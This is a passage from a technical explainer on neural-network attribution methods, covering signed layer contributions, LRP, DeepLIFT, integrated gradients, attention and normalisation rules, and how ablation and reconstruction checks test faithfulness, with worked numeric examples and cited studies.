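The net is the same in every row because it is the sum of all the parts, but the positive and negative totals change. Merging parts with opposite signs always shrinks both totals, and splitting a part can enlarge them. For example, the statement "this layer has no positive influence on the score" is true in the last row and false in the first. Percentages have the same problem. The +5 neuron supplies 500 per cent of its sublayer's contribution.

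No finest division of a layer's output exists that would fix its positive and negative totals. Any vector $c$ equals $(c + v) + (-v)$, so if $v$ has a dot product of 100 with the score direction, a contribution of +1 splits into +101 and −100. Heads and neurons are less arbitrary parts, because each has its own weights and a researcher can switch each one off separately. Some methods also apply rules that keep positive and negative parts separate inside a nonlinear layer.

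This kind of cancellation also occurs in trained models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested how each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct affects a word that the instruction forbids. Most heads had almost no effect. A few suppressed the word and a few amplified it, by up to about 4 logits in either direction. Combining all the heads into a single number for "attention" would hide both groups.

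Cancellation also makes it hard to judge whether an explanation is complete. Researchers often look for a circuit, a set of components that together produce some behaviour, and check how much of the score it recovers. Suppose a model's positive components add up to +10 and its negative ones to −5, for a score of 5. A circuit with half of the positive total and none of the negative components also reaches 5, so it appears to explain the full score. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to compare the full output distributions of the circuit and the model, which penalises deviations in both directions but is also affected by variation unrelated to the behaviour.

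### Signs in the forbidden-word study

Rana's study provides a full set of signed contributions from a trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,500 prompts, each with one natural single-word answer, were divided equally among idioms, factual questions, common-sense questions, creative prompts and surreal prompts. The model had to answer each in one word, once freely and once with an instruction not to use the natural answer. The instruction failed more often when the natural answer had a higher probability without it. In random samples, the forbidden word appeared 5 per cent of the time when that probability was below 20 per cent, and 44 per cent when it was at least 80 per cent.

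In analysing the layer contributions, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the word. Among the prompts with a probability of at least 80 per cent, 438 were failures and 465 were successes. Without the instruction, the average probability of the word's first token was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes. With the instruction, it fell to 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

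The signs were the same in both groups. In layers 25 to 27, attention lowered the forbidden word's score, and did so more strongly with the instruction than without it. The MLP sublayers raised the word's score in every late layer, with or without the instruction, and most strongly in layer 27.

| Layer 27, with the instruction | Failures | Successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayer | −0.78 | −1.18 | +0.40 |
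| MLP sublayer | +12.43 | +9.66 | +2.77 |
| Both | +11.65 | +8.48 | +3.17 |

The signs alone don't explain why the model sometimes fails, because only the sizes of the contributions differ between the groups. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly the same in both groups, so the gap of 3.17 must come mainly from how the network responded to the instruction. At this position, the model attended to the words "Do not" equally in both groups, and to the forbidden word almost equally, so there is little evidence that it failed because it overlooked the instruction.

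It is also somewhat generous to say that the MLP sublayers pushed "towards" the word, because Rana split the word's raw logit, and the same sublayers may have raised a competing word by more. Comparing failures with successes is safer, because both sides use the same reference. Some gap between them was still inevitable, because failures are by definition prompts on which the forbidden word beat its competitors. This favours prompts where the word's logit was high, and a higher logit requires larger contributions from some part of the network, which the split identifies.

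Rana also tested the late layers by activation patching, copying activity from one run of a model into another. On 250 prompts, half failures and half successes, Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the stream from the run without the instruction, one layer at a time. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.07 after layers 20 to 25, by 0.24 after layer 26 and by 0.38 after layer 27. The last figure is the instruction's whole effect in that group, because only the output head comes after layer 27. In failures, the same replacement lowered the probability, by as much as 0.15 after layer 24, so the instruction had evidently made the forbidden word more likely in that group.

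Replacing only one attention sublayer's output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single attention sublayer at that position was responsible for most of the suppression. Rana didn't replace the MLP outputs separately, so the contributions are the only evidence for their part in the failures. The study also didn't split attention into heads, so the −1.18 in successes could be the sum of much larger positive and negative effects, as in Llama 3. The pattern of negative contributions from attention and positive ones from MLPs may not hold in other models. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) found a circuit of 35 components in Llama-2 for the same kind of conflict, and seven of them were MLP sublayers.

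## How are contributions traced through nonlinear layers?

Direct logit attribution takes each component's output as given. In Rana's study, it assigned +12.4 logits of a forbidden word's score to the last MLP sublayer, but didn't divide that amount among the earlier layers whose outputs fed into the sublayer. Tracing the score further back requires dividing a nonlinear function's output among its inputs, and the distributive law no longer applies. Several methods do this layer by layer, starting from the output, each with its own rule for the division. Most come from research on image classifiers.

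### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to show which pixels lead a classifier to report, say, a cat. Their method, LRP for short, assigns the whole score to the output neuron. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, one layer after another, until it reaches the pixels. They call a share relevance, $R$, and require the relevances in every layer to add up to the score:

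$$\text{score} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_{d} R_d^{(\ell)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}.$$

Under the conservation condition, each layer's relevances add up to the entire score, so adding relevances from different layers would count the score more than once. Direct logit attribution instead splits one total among all the layers.

In a transformer, the first backward step gives the same contributions as direct logit attribution. In the earlier example, the final vector is (1, 7), the score direction is (2, 1), the scale is 5 and the score is 1.8. The entries of the final vector have relevances of 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4 and 1 × 7 / 5 = 1.4. The first entry is the sum of 2 from the embedding, −3 from the attention sublayer and 2 from the MLP sublayer, so its 0.4 divides proportionally into 0.8, −1.2 and 0.8. The second entry's 1.4 divides into 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Adding the shares for each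 component gives 1.0, −0.8 and 1.6, as before.

LRP then passes the MLP sublayer's 1.6 back to its input, which consists of the embedding and the attention output. Suppose the rules send 2.0 of it to the attention output and −0.4 to the embedding. Their shares become 1.2 and 0.6, which still add up to 1.8. The attention sublayer's share has changed from negative to positive because it now includes the attention output's effect through the MLP sublayer. The MLP sublayer no longer has a share of its own at this depth, and adding its 1.6 to the other two shares would bring the total to 3.4.

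Conservation by itself is a weak requirement. Take a single unit with two inputs, one that adds 3 and one that subtracts 2, followed by a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(3 - 2) = 1.$$

If $y$ is the score, conservation requires the two shares to add up to 1. Bach and colleagues point out that one could divide the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input, which here gives 0.6 and 0.4. These shares satisfy conservation, but they make an input that lowered the output look like evidence for it. Bach and colleagues conclude that conservation does not guarantee a unique or meaningful split.

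They proposed dividing relevance in proportion to the signed amounts instead. Let $a_i$ be the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to neuron $j$, whose value before the ReLU is $z_j = \sum_k a_k w_{kj} + b_j$. With a small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero, the formula becomes the epsilon rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

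For the example unit, with a tiny $\varepsilon$, the shares are 3/1 × 1 = 3 and −2/1 × 1 = −2. The ReLU has only one input, so that input receives the whole amount.

The epsilon rule can produce very large relevances when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If a unit computes ReLU(3 − 2.9) = 0.1 and a later weight multiplies this by 10, the unit has a relevance of 1 and its inputs get 30 and −29. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 reduces these to 15 and −14.5, but they add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. Biases also absorb relevance, since $z_j$ includes $b_j$ but no input receives the bias's share. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that the input relevances therefore add up to the logit only in a model without biases. They suggest setting all biases to zero to test the code.

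The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative inputs separately. Write $[u]^+$ for $\max(u, 0)$ and $[u]^-$ for $\max(-u, 0)$. Leaving out the biases and $\varepsilon$, which enter the denominators, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^+} - \beta \frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

The positive inputs together receive $\alpha$ times the neuron's relevance, and the negative inputs together receive $-\beta$ times it. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the example unit's shares are 2 and −1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, they are 1 and 0, so the explanation omits the negative input.

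Fixing the two totals in advance avoids the huge values that cancel under the epsilon rule, but it also has odd effects. If the positive input grows from 3 to 5, the output becomes ReLU(5 − 2) = 3, and the rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ gives shares of 6 and −3. The negative input still subtracts 2, but its share has tripled from −1 to −3. A unit with only positive inputs would pass on twice the relevance it has, so $\alpha - \beta = 1$ ensures conservation only where both signs occur.

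*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the alpha-beta rule mathematically. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move through the network from output to input, and proves that on ReLU networks the rule's shares follow from the players' equilibrium strategies. Earlier theory covered only $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The new derivation covers the whole family of alpha-beta rules, but the user still has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

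### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, divide a difference instead of the score itself. Their method, DeepLIFT, needs a reference input, such as a blank image. It runs the network on both inputs and records by how much each neuron's activation differs between them. The contributions must then add up to the difference in output:

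$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta y = y - y^0,$$

where $y^0$ is the output for the reference. A multiplier, $m = C / \Delta x$, is a contribution divided by the change in the input that caused it. Multipliers work like slopes over a finite distance, and multiplying them along each path and adding up the paths gives the multiplier for a whole stack of layers. This makes it possible to compute all contributions in one backward pass.

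Shrikumar and colleagues noticed that slopes can be zero even where an input matters. Their example is equivalent to $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and setting either input to 0 doesn't change it. All slopes are also zero at that point, and the epsilon rule assigns the whole score to the constant 1 at the start of the formula, which acts as a bias. But setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output to 0. With both inputs at 0 as the reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives each input a contribution of 0.5.

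The Rescale rule multiplies every share that passes through a nonlinear function by $\Delta y / \Delta x$, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. For ReLU(3 − 2) and a reference in which both inputs are zero, the ratio is 1/1, so the shares are 3 and −2, as with the epsilon rule. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier DeepLIFT preprint, explains why the two rules often agree. In networks with piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, LRP reduces to gradient × input, which is each input multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to that input. If all biases and reference inputs are also zero, DeepLIFT gives similar results.

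The epsilon rule and DeepLIFT treat biases differently. Suppose the −2 in the example is the unit's bias rather than an input. The epsilon rule gives the remaining input a share of 3, and the bias absorbs −2. In DeepLIFT, the bias is the same in the actual and reference runs, so it cancels when the two are compared. The reference output is ReLU(−2) = 0, so the output has risen by 1, and DeepLIFT assigns that whole increase to the input. As the input crosses the threshold at 2, its share changes smoothly under DeepLIFT but jumps from 0 to about 2 under the epsilon rule.

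The reference can change the result just as much. In the earlier example with two real inputs, a reference with the first input at 3 and the second at 0 has an output of 3 and gives shares of 0 and −2. A reference with the first at 0 and the second at 2 gives shares of 1 and 0. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used an all-black image for handwritten digits, and either average letter frequencies or shuffled versions of the original sequence for DNA. The other response in a preference pair is harder to use as a reference, because two responses of different lengths don't have matching activations at each token position.

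DeepLIFT's other rule for nonlinear functions, RevealCancel, deals with a weakness of Rescale. The smaller of two numbers can be written as

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2),$$

and for inputs of 3 and 2 this contains our unit: 3 − ReLU(3 − 2) = 2. Rescale gives the two inputs shares of 3 and −2 in the ReLU's output. Subtracting these from the leading 3 leaves 0 for the first input and 2 for the second. But the minimum depends on both inputs, because either of them could pull it down to zero.

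*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes how RevealCancel changes this. The rule adds up the positive changes in a unit's input to one number, $p$, and the negative changes to another, $n$. The positive part's effect is the average of what it does before and after the negative part has arrived. For a function $f$ and a reference input $z^0$,

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z^0 + p) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z^0 + p + n) - f(z^0 + n)\big],$$

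and the negative part's effect has the same form with $p$ and $n$ exchanged. In our unit, $p = 3$, $n = -2$ and $z^0 = 0$. The positive part raises the output by 3 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, which averages to 2. The negative part has no effect if it comes first, because the output is already zero, and lowers it by 2 if it comes second, which averages to −1. The shares are 2 and −1, and in the minimum each input now gets 1.

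*ISeeU* (2019), which used DeepLIFT to explain mortality predictions in intensive care, points out that RevealCancel's averages are Shapley values of the positive and negative parts. In game theory, a participant's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the participants could join. RevealCancel computes these values exactly only within each unit, so its result for a whole network is approximate.

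RevealCancel also assigns shares when a unit outputs zero. For ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, the epsilon, alpha-beta and Rescale rules give both inputs zero. RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1, which shows that the negative input cancelled the output the positive input would have produced alone. With the other rules, a reader could miss that one layer suppresses another.

### Integrated gradients

LRP and DeepLIFT look inside the network at individual units. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, treats it as a single function $F$. The method moves from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ in a straight line and adds up the slopes along the way:

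$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt.$$

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states that the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This property, called completeness, makes the method comparable to the others. In our unit, with both inputs starting at zero, the sum inside the ReLU is positive along the entire line, so the slopes stay at 1 and −1, and the shares are 3 and −2.

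| Method | Share of the input that adds 3 | Share of the input that subtracts 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, tiny ε | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Rescale, zero reference | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, 2 and 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| RevealCancel, zero reference | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All six rows satisfy conservation, so it can't be used to choose between them. Their three different answers come from different orders of adding the inputs. Adding the positive input first raises the output to 3, and the negative input then lowers it by 2. Adding the negative input first leaves the output at 0, and the positive input then raises it by 1. Averaging the two orders gives 2 and −1. None of the rows gives the effect of removing one input at a time. Removing the positive input lowers the output by 1, and removing the negative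 input raises it by 2. Shares of 1 and −2 would match those effects, but they add up to −1 instead of the output of 1, so they violate conservation.

Some of the agreement in the table is a coincidence. For example, RevealCancel splits ReLU(5 − 2) = 3 into contributions of 4 and −1, while the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 2 and beta = 1 splits it into 6 and −3.

Further requirements can narrow the choice. One is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that always produce the same outputs for the same inputs get the same attributions. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, but LRP and DeepLIFT don't. A curved path from the baseline to the input would also meet it and give a complete result, so it doesn't establish that the straight line used by integrated gradients is the only option. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom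 and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method was unique. It proves that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying certain longer lists of axioms. One list combines completeness, linearity, symmetric monotonicity, and a rule that irrelevant inputs get no attribution. Someone who doesn't need every axiom on such a list has no mathematical reason to prefer the straight line.

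The choice also matters in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper recommends that researchers always report the reference and the conservation rule with the result. A claim such as "layer 12 lowers the score by 2" would need the same details if any part of that contribution passed through a nonlinear function.

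Another option is to design the network so that its contributions add up without a separate rule. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds image classifiers from layers without biases, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying these matrices together gives exact contributions to each logit from any layer, using the same computation that produces the prediction. In one example, the colour yellow supplies 4.3 per cent of the logit for "school bus". However, this method treats the matrices as fixed for a given input, so it leaves out how a change in the input would change them.

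### Attention and normalisation

Transformers add three difficulties: smooth activation functions, normalisation, and attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

Activation functions are the easiest nonlinear layers to handle because each output depends on a single input, so LRP passes all the output's relevance to that input, as it does with ReLU. For SiLU, the smooth function in Llama's MLP sublayers, an input of 2 gives an output of 1.76. LRP in effect replaces the curve with a straight line from the origin to that point. The line's slope is 0.88, while the curve's slope at 2 is 1.09. Rescale uses the same line when the reference is zero.

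An early application, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), ran LRP backwards through a transformer and stopped at a chosen layer to rank its attention heads. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, then worked out what goes wrong with gradient × input, which is equivalent to LRP in simpler networks. For LayerNorm without its learned gain and bias, the relevance of the inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ is related by

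$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance gets through. The slopes cancel because normalisation removes the vector's length.

RMSNorm has the same problem. In the example with the final vector (1, 7) and a score of 1.8, gradient × input assigns the two entries contributions of 0.364 and −0.364, which add up to zero. If we hold the scale at 5, the contributions are 0.4 and 1.4, which add up to 1.8. The second contribution is negative under gradient × input because a small increase in that entry would raise the scale by a larger percentage than the numerator.

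Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the division factor in every normalisation layer as a constant. Direct logit attribution does the same at the last normalisation layer.

An attention head's output is $\sum_i p_i v_i$, with attention weights $p_i$ and value vectors $v_i$. Ali and colleagues show that gradient × input also violates conservation here, because the weights and the values both depend on the same tokens. They therefore treat the weights as constants too, which makes the head a linear map and assigns all relevance to the values. Researchers can implement both rules by marking the two quantities as constants in the code and running ordinary gradient × input. Later papers call this version CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

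CP-LRP gives no credit for where a head looks. If an earlier component makes a head attend to the word "not", and a second component supplied the information at that word, only the second gets a share through this head. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP, from 2024, tries to correct this by dividing the relevance of every product equally between its two factors. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, their values are 4 and −4, and the output of 3 − 1 = 2 is the score:

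| Rule | First value | Second value | First weight | Second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The weights' shares then have to pass back through the softmax. If $Z_i$ is the softmax's input for token $i$ (an attention logit), AttnLRP uses

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \Big( R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_k R_{p_k} \Big),$$

and afterwards divides each result equally between the query and key vectors whose product is $Z_i$. Attention logits of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights in the table. The formula gives them relevances of 0.82 and 0, so 0.18 of the weights' total of 1 is lost. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but Arras and colleagues say that the softmax rule doesn't, and this example agrees with them. They justify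 the loss by comparing it to a bias: a softmax produces positive weights even if all its inputs are zero.

The formula's relevances also change when the same amount is added to every attention logit, even though the softmax weights do not. Logits of 0 and −1.10 give exactly the same weights as before, but the relevances become 0 and 0.82, so the whole share moves from the first token to the second. A bias in the key vectors can cause such a shift, since it adds the same amount to every attention logit of a given query.

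You and colleagues found a related inconsistency when relevance is divided equally between the factors of a product. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying the first two numbers first, the relevance of 24 splits into 12 for their product and 12 for the 4, so the final shares are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any of the three numbers to zero would remove the entire 24. The order of multiplication also changed the relevances in small image classifiers they trained with attention but no softmax.

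The experimental results don't settle which version is better. AttnLRP did best in its developers' own tests, while You et al. found that CP-LRP came closer to the effect of removing inputs one at a time. On an image transformer, *Playing the Network Backward* compared its rule, which treats the attention weights as constants, with ordinary gradients through the attention block. The share of the attribution that fell on the pictured object was 0.711 with constant weights and 0.624 with gradients. For layer contributions, CP-LRP has the advantage of being simple to interpret, because its shares describe what the model did with the information it moved, given its attention pattern. It would be a poor choice for finding the components that produced that pattern.

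### Writing a network as a difference of two convex functions

The methods so far split a score by assigning shares to inputs. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, instead rewrite the network itself as $f = g - h$. Both $g$ and $h$ are monotone, meaning that they never fall when an input rises, and convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. The construction starts from the identity

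$$\text{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b.$$

Our unit becomes max(3, 2) − 2 = 3 − 2. For a full layer, they split the weight matrix into its positive part $W^+$ and negative part $W^-$, both with non-negative entries, so that $W = W^+ - W^-$. Each layer then carries two vectors, $a^+$ and $a^-$, whose difference is the original activation:

$$z^+ = W^+ a^+ + W^- a^-, \qquad z^- = W^- a^+ + W^+ a^-,$$

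$$a^+_{\text{new}} = \max(z^+, z^-), \qquad a^-_{\text{new}} = z^-.$$

A negative weight moves a contribution from one vector to the other instead of subtracting it. For example, ReLU(2 − 3) outputs zero, but the split represents it as 3 − 3, so the two vectors still reflect inputs that cancelled in the original network.

This split isn't unique either. Adding the same number to both sides leaves the difference unchanged, so 3 − 2 and 103 − 102 are equally valid for our unit. More generally, we can add any monotone convex function to both $g$ and $h$, so the sizes of the two sides mean little by themselves.

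Zimmermann and Loho need this freedom because, without subtraction, the numbers in the two streams grow enormously with depth. They therefore rescale or shift the activations in both streams. They also subtract part of the gradients during the backward pass, with the amount controlled by a parameter between 0 and 0.5. The gradients are those of the split network at 0 and multiples of the original network's gradients at 0.5.

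They tested the method on VGG16, an image classifier, using 566 pictures from 50 classes. They scored explanations with the Pointing Game, which measures the share of pictures in which the highest point of the explanation lies on the object. The best version of SplitCAM, which multiplies a layer's activations in one stream by these adjusted gradients, scored 0.938, compared with 0.887 for the strongest older method. A random explanation scored 0.458 because the objects often fill much of the picture.

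It is less clear that splitting the network caused the improvement. This version of SplitCAM scored 0.938 with the setting at 0.4, but 0.868 at 0.5, 0.613 at 0.3 and 0.855 at 0. So the unadjusted gradients of the split network did slightly worse than those of the original one, and the gain came from a mixture that Zimmermann and Loho had tuned on 50 other pictures. On a second classifier, ResNet18, the best score was 0.972, compared with 0.971 for an existing method. LRP applied to the split network scored higher than ordinary LRP on VGG16 (0.871 against 0.680) but lower on ResNet18 (0.587 against 0.852). The Pointing Game also measures only whether an explanation highlights the object, although a classifier may well have used the background.

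Zimmermann and Loho show how to split transformers mathematically but haven't yet adapted their explanation methods to transformers. We therefore can't currently use these methods to analyze the layers of a reward model.

### Positive and negative contributions in ResNet-50

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) examined how signed contributions change with depth in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using 50,000 pictures. Each layer of ResNet-50 contains many channels, and each channel is a grid of neurons that respond to the same feature in different parts of the picture. The researchers applied integrated gradients to the neurons of a hidden layer instead of the pixels, using the highest logit as the score and approximating the integral in 10 steps.

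For each picture and layer, they then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. To test whether the network actually uses these groups, they removed the channels in them. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected the others. Groups found from contributions worked better in these tests than groups found from activations alone.

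Melander and colleagues also added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In the early layers, the two totals were strongly correlated, so channels that raised the score a lot in some parts of the picture also lowered it a lot in others. This correlation weakened with depth, and the contributions of later channels mostly had one sign. Contributions also became concentrated in fewer channels. Melander and colleagues suggest that early features such as edges are strongly correlated across a picture, and that channels need both signs to remove this redundancy.

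Part of the trend probably follows from the architecture. After the last block, ResNet-50 averages each channel over the picture and multiplies the average by one weight per class. These activations are never negative, so with a baseline of zero, all of a last-block channel's contributions to a class's logit have the same sign as its weight for that class. Earlier channels can have contributions of both signs, because several nonlinear layers still separate them from the output. The grids also shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 locations through the network, which leaves fewer places where opposite signs could occur.

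## How is a decomposition checked for faithfulness?

Different rules split the same score differently, so we need a way to test a list of contributions that doesn't rely on the rule that produced it. A quick first test is to add up the contributions and compare the total with the model's score. A second test is to alter the network and check whether the score changes by the amounts the contributions predict. Only the second tests faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does.

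### Do the contributions add up?

The reconstruction check divides the sum of all contributions and the bias by the model's score from the same run. The ratio should be 1, apart from rounding errors, whose size depends on the number format. Neighbouring numbers differ by at most one part in 8 million in float32, one part in 1,000 in float16, and one part in 128 in bfloat16, a common format for running language models. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so if a component adds 0.4 to an entry of 200, the stream stays at 200. The component's stored output still contains the 0.4, so the sum of contributions includes an amount that rounding removed from the stream.

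As a rule of thumb, a discrepancy of more than 0.01 per cent in float32, or about 1 per cent in lower-precision formats, needs an explanation. Repeating the run in float32 usually settles a doubtful case. When large contributions cancel, the ratio of the summed contributions to the score can also be far from 1 even if nothing is wrong. If +500 and −499 make a score of 1, an error of 0.1 per cent in each can shift the total by almost 1, so the ratio could be anywhere between 0 and 2. Dividing the discrepancy by the sum of the contributions' absolute values, here 999, is safer.

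The check needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. A lower limit catches missing components, but the total can also come out too high, for example if the code counts a bias twice. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson described a split of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that had passed with a ratio of 3.05, because the check required at least 0.90 and had no maximum. It split the stream's value along one direction at a middle layer, a direction associated with refusing requests, rather than the final score. The code had left out the normalisation that OLMo applies to each sublayer's output. With that included, the ratio was 0.9999, and the check now requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10.

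The error inflated the contributions about threefold and also changed their proportions. The MLP sublayers' share of the total was 0.23 before the correction and 0.384 after it, so dividing all the numbers by 3.05 would not have fixed them. The new band is still wide enough to pass a split that omits a component worth 8 per cent of the total, and the corrected split would have passed with a band a hundredth as wide. It also helps to check each input separately, because an overshoot on one input and an undershoot on another can average to 1.

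Even a network with random weights passes the check. So does a split made without using the network. In the earlier example with the final vector (1, 7) and a score of 1.8, we could give each of the three components 0.6. Sarpong and Commey call this kind of check trivial for methods that satisfy it by design, such as direct logit attribution.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how internal features influence each other in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], runs the two tests separately for this reason. It computes contributions on a simplified replacement for the model and confirms that they add up there. Because these contributions could still mispredict the original model, the researchers also switch off features in the original, one at a time. For each graph, they compare the predicted influence with the actual change for 870 ordered pairs of features. The graphs come from the paper's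 own case studies, so they are not a random sample.

### Direct and total effect

Removing a component can mean two different things. Its direct effect is the change in score when we take its output out of the final sum and leave all the other outputs as they were. Its total effect is the change when we take the output out at the component's own layer and let all later components recompute theirs. With a final RMSNorm, the direct effect of component $i$ is

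$$\frac{\tilde{w} \cdot h}{\text{rms}(h)} - \frac{\tilde{w} \cdot (h - c_i)}{\text{rms}(h - c_i)}.$$

In the example, the attention sublayer adds (−3, 2). If we removed it but kept the MLP sublayer's output at (2, 4), the final vector would be (4, 5), the scale 4.53 and the score 2.87. The total effect also includes any change in the MLP sublayer's output. If that output became (−2, 1), the final vector would be (0, 2) and the score 1.41.

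| Measure for the attention sublayer | What changes when we remove it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Only the sum | −0.8 |
| Direct effect | The sum and the final scale | 1.8 − 2.87 = −1.07 |
| Total effect | The sum, the final scale and the MLP output | 1.8 − 1.41 = +0.39 |

A component's contribution should match its direct effect, because both take the other components' outputs as given. The difference between −0.8 and −1.07 comes entirely from the final scale. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the scale constant when measuring direct effects, which makes the contribution and the direct effect identical. Baroni and colleagues recompute the scale and find an average error of 49 per cent for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small.

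A contribution doesn't have to match the total effect, so their opposite signs in this example don't mean that the contributions were miscalculated.

As with the ReLU unit, the effects of removing one part at a time don't add up to the score. The direct effects of the three components are 0.87, −1.07 and 1.35, which total 1.15, but the score is 1.8. A list of contributions that predicted these effects perfectly would therefore fail the reconstruction check.

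McGrath and colleagues compared contributions with total effects for every sublayer of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts tested factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated, and for most prompts and layers the contribution was larger. They had expected the total effect to be larger, since removing a sublayer should also disrupt the later ones that depend on it. Instead, later layers changed their outputs in ways that partly made up for the loss. Unsurprisingly, the measures agreed better in late layers, which have few components after them. For the last sublayer, the direct and total effects are the same.

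The choice between measuring direct and total effect matters less for components that mostly affect the output directly. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied attention heads that promote the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". It attributed 33 per cent of a head's useful effect to this behaviour when measuring direct effect, and 30 per cent when measuring total effect. For simple copying, the figures were 11 and 6.2 per cent, a larger relative difference.

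### What to put in the component's place

The experimenter also chooses what replaces the missing output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input chosen at random. Direct logit attribution measures contributions relative to zero, so zero ablation is the natural comparison. Before comparing the contributions with mean ablation, we have to subtract each component's average contribution.

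Suppose a head adds 100 to the stream on every input. Zero ablation may badly degrade the model's predictions because later layers rely on that value, even though it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would change nothing. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses this argument for a small transformer that continues sequences following a simple linear rule. The heads in its first layer had contributions close to zero, and replacing their outputs with averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these outputs hardly depend on the input. That seems fair because both errors are so small, although the error did double.

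*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which an ablation can harm a model. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried, and only this harm reflects how important the component was. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one. The replacement value may also conflict with information from other components and produce activations that never occurred in training, and the model's behaviour on such activations is poor evidence of how it normally works.

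They propose replacing the output with whatever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X; a),\, M(X))\big].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(X; a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so the paper attributes any further damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing. In practice, the constant starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent.

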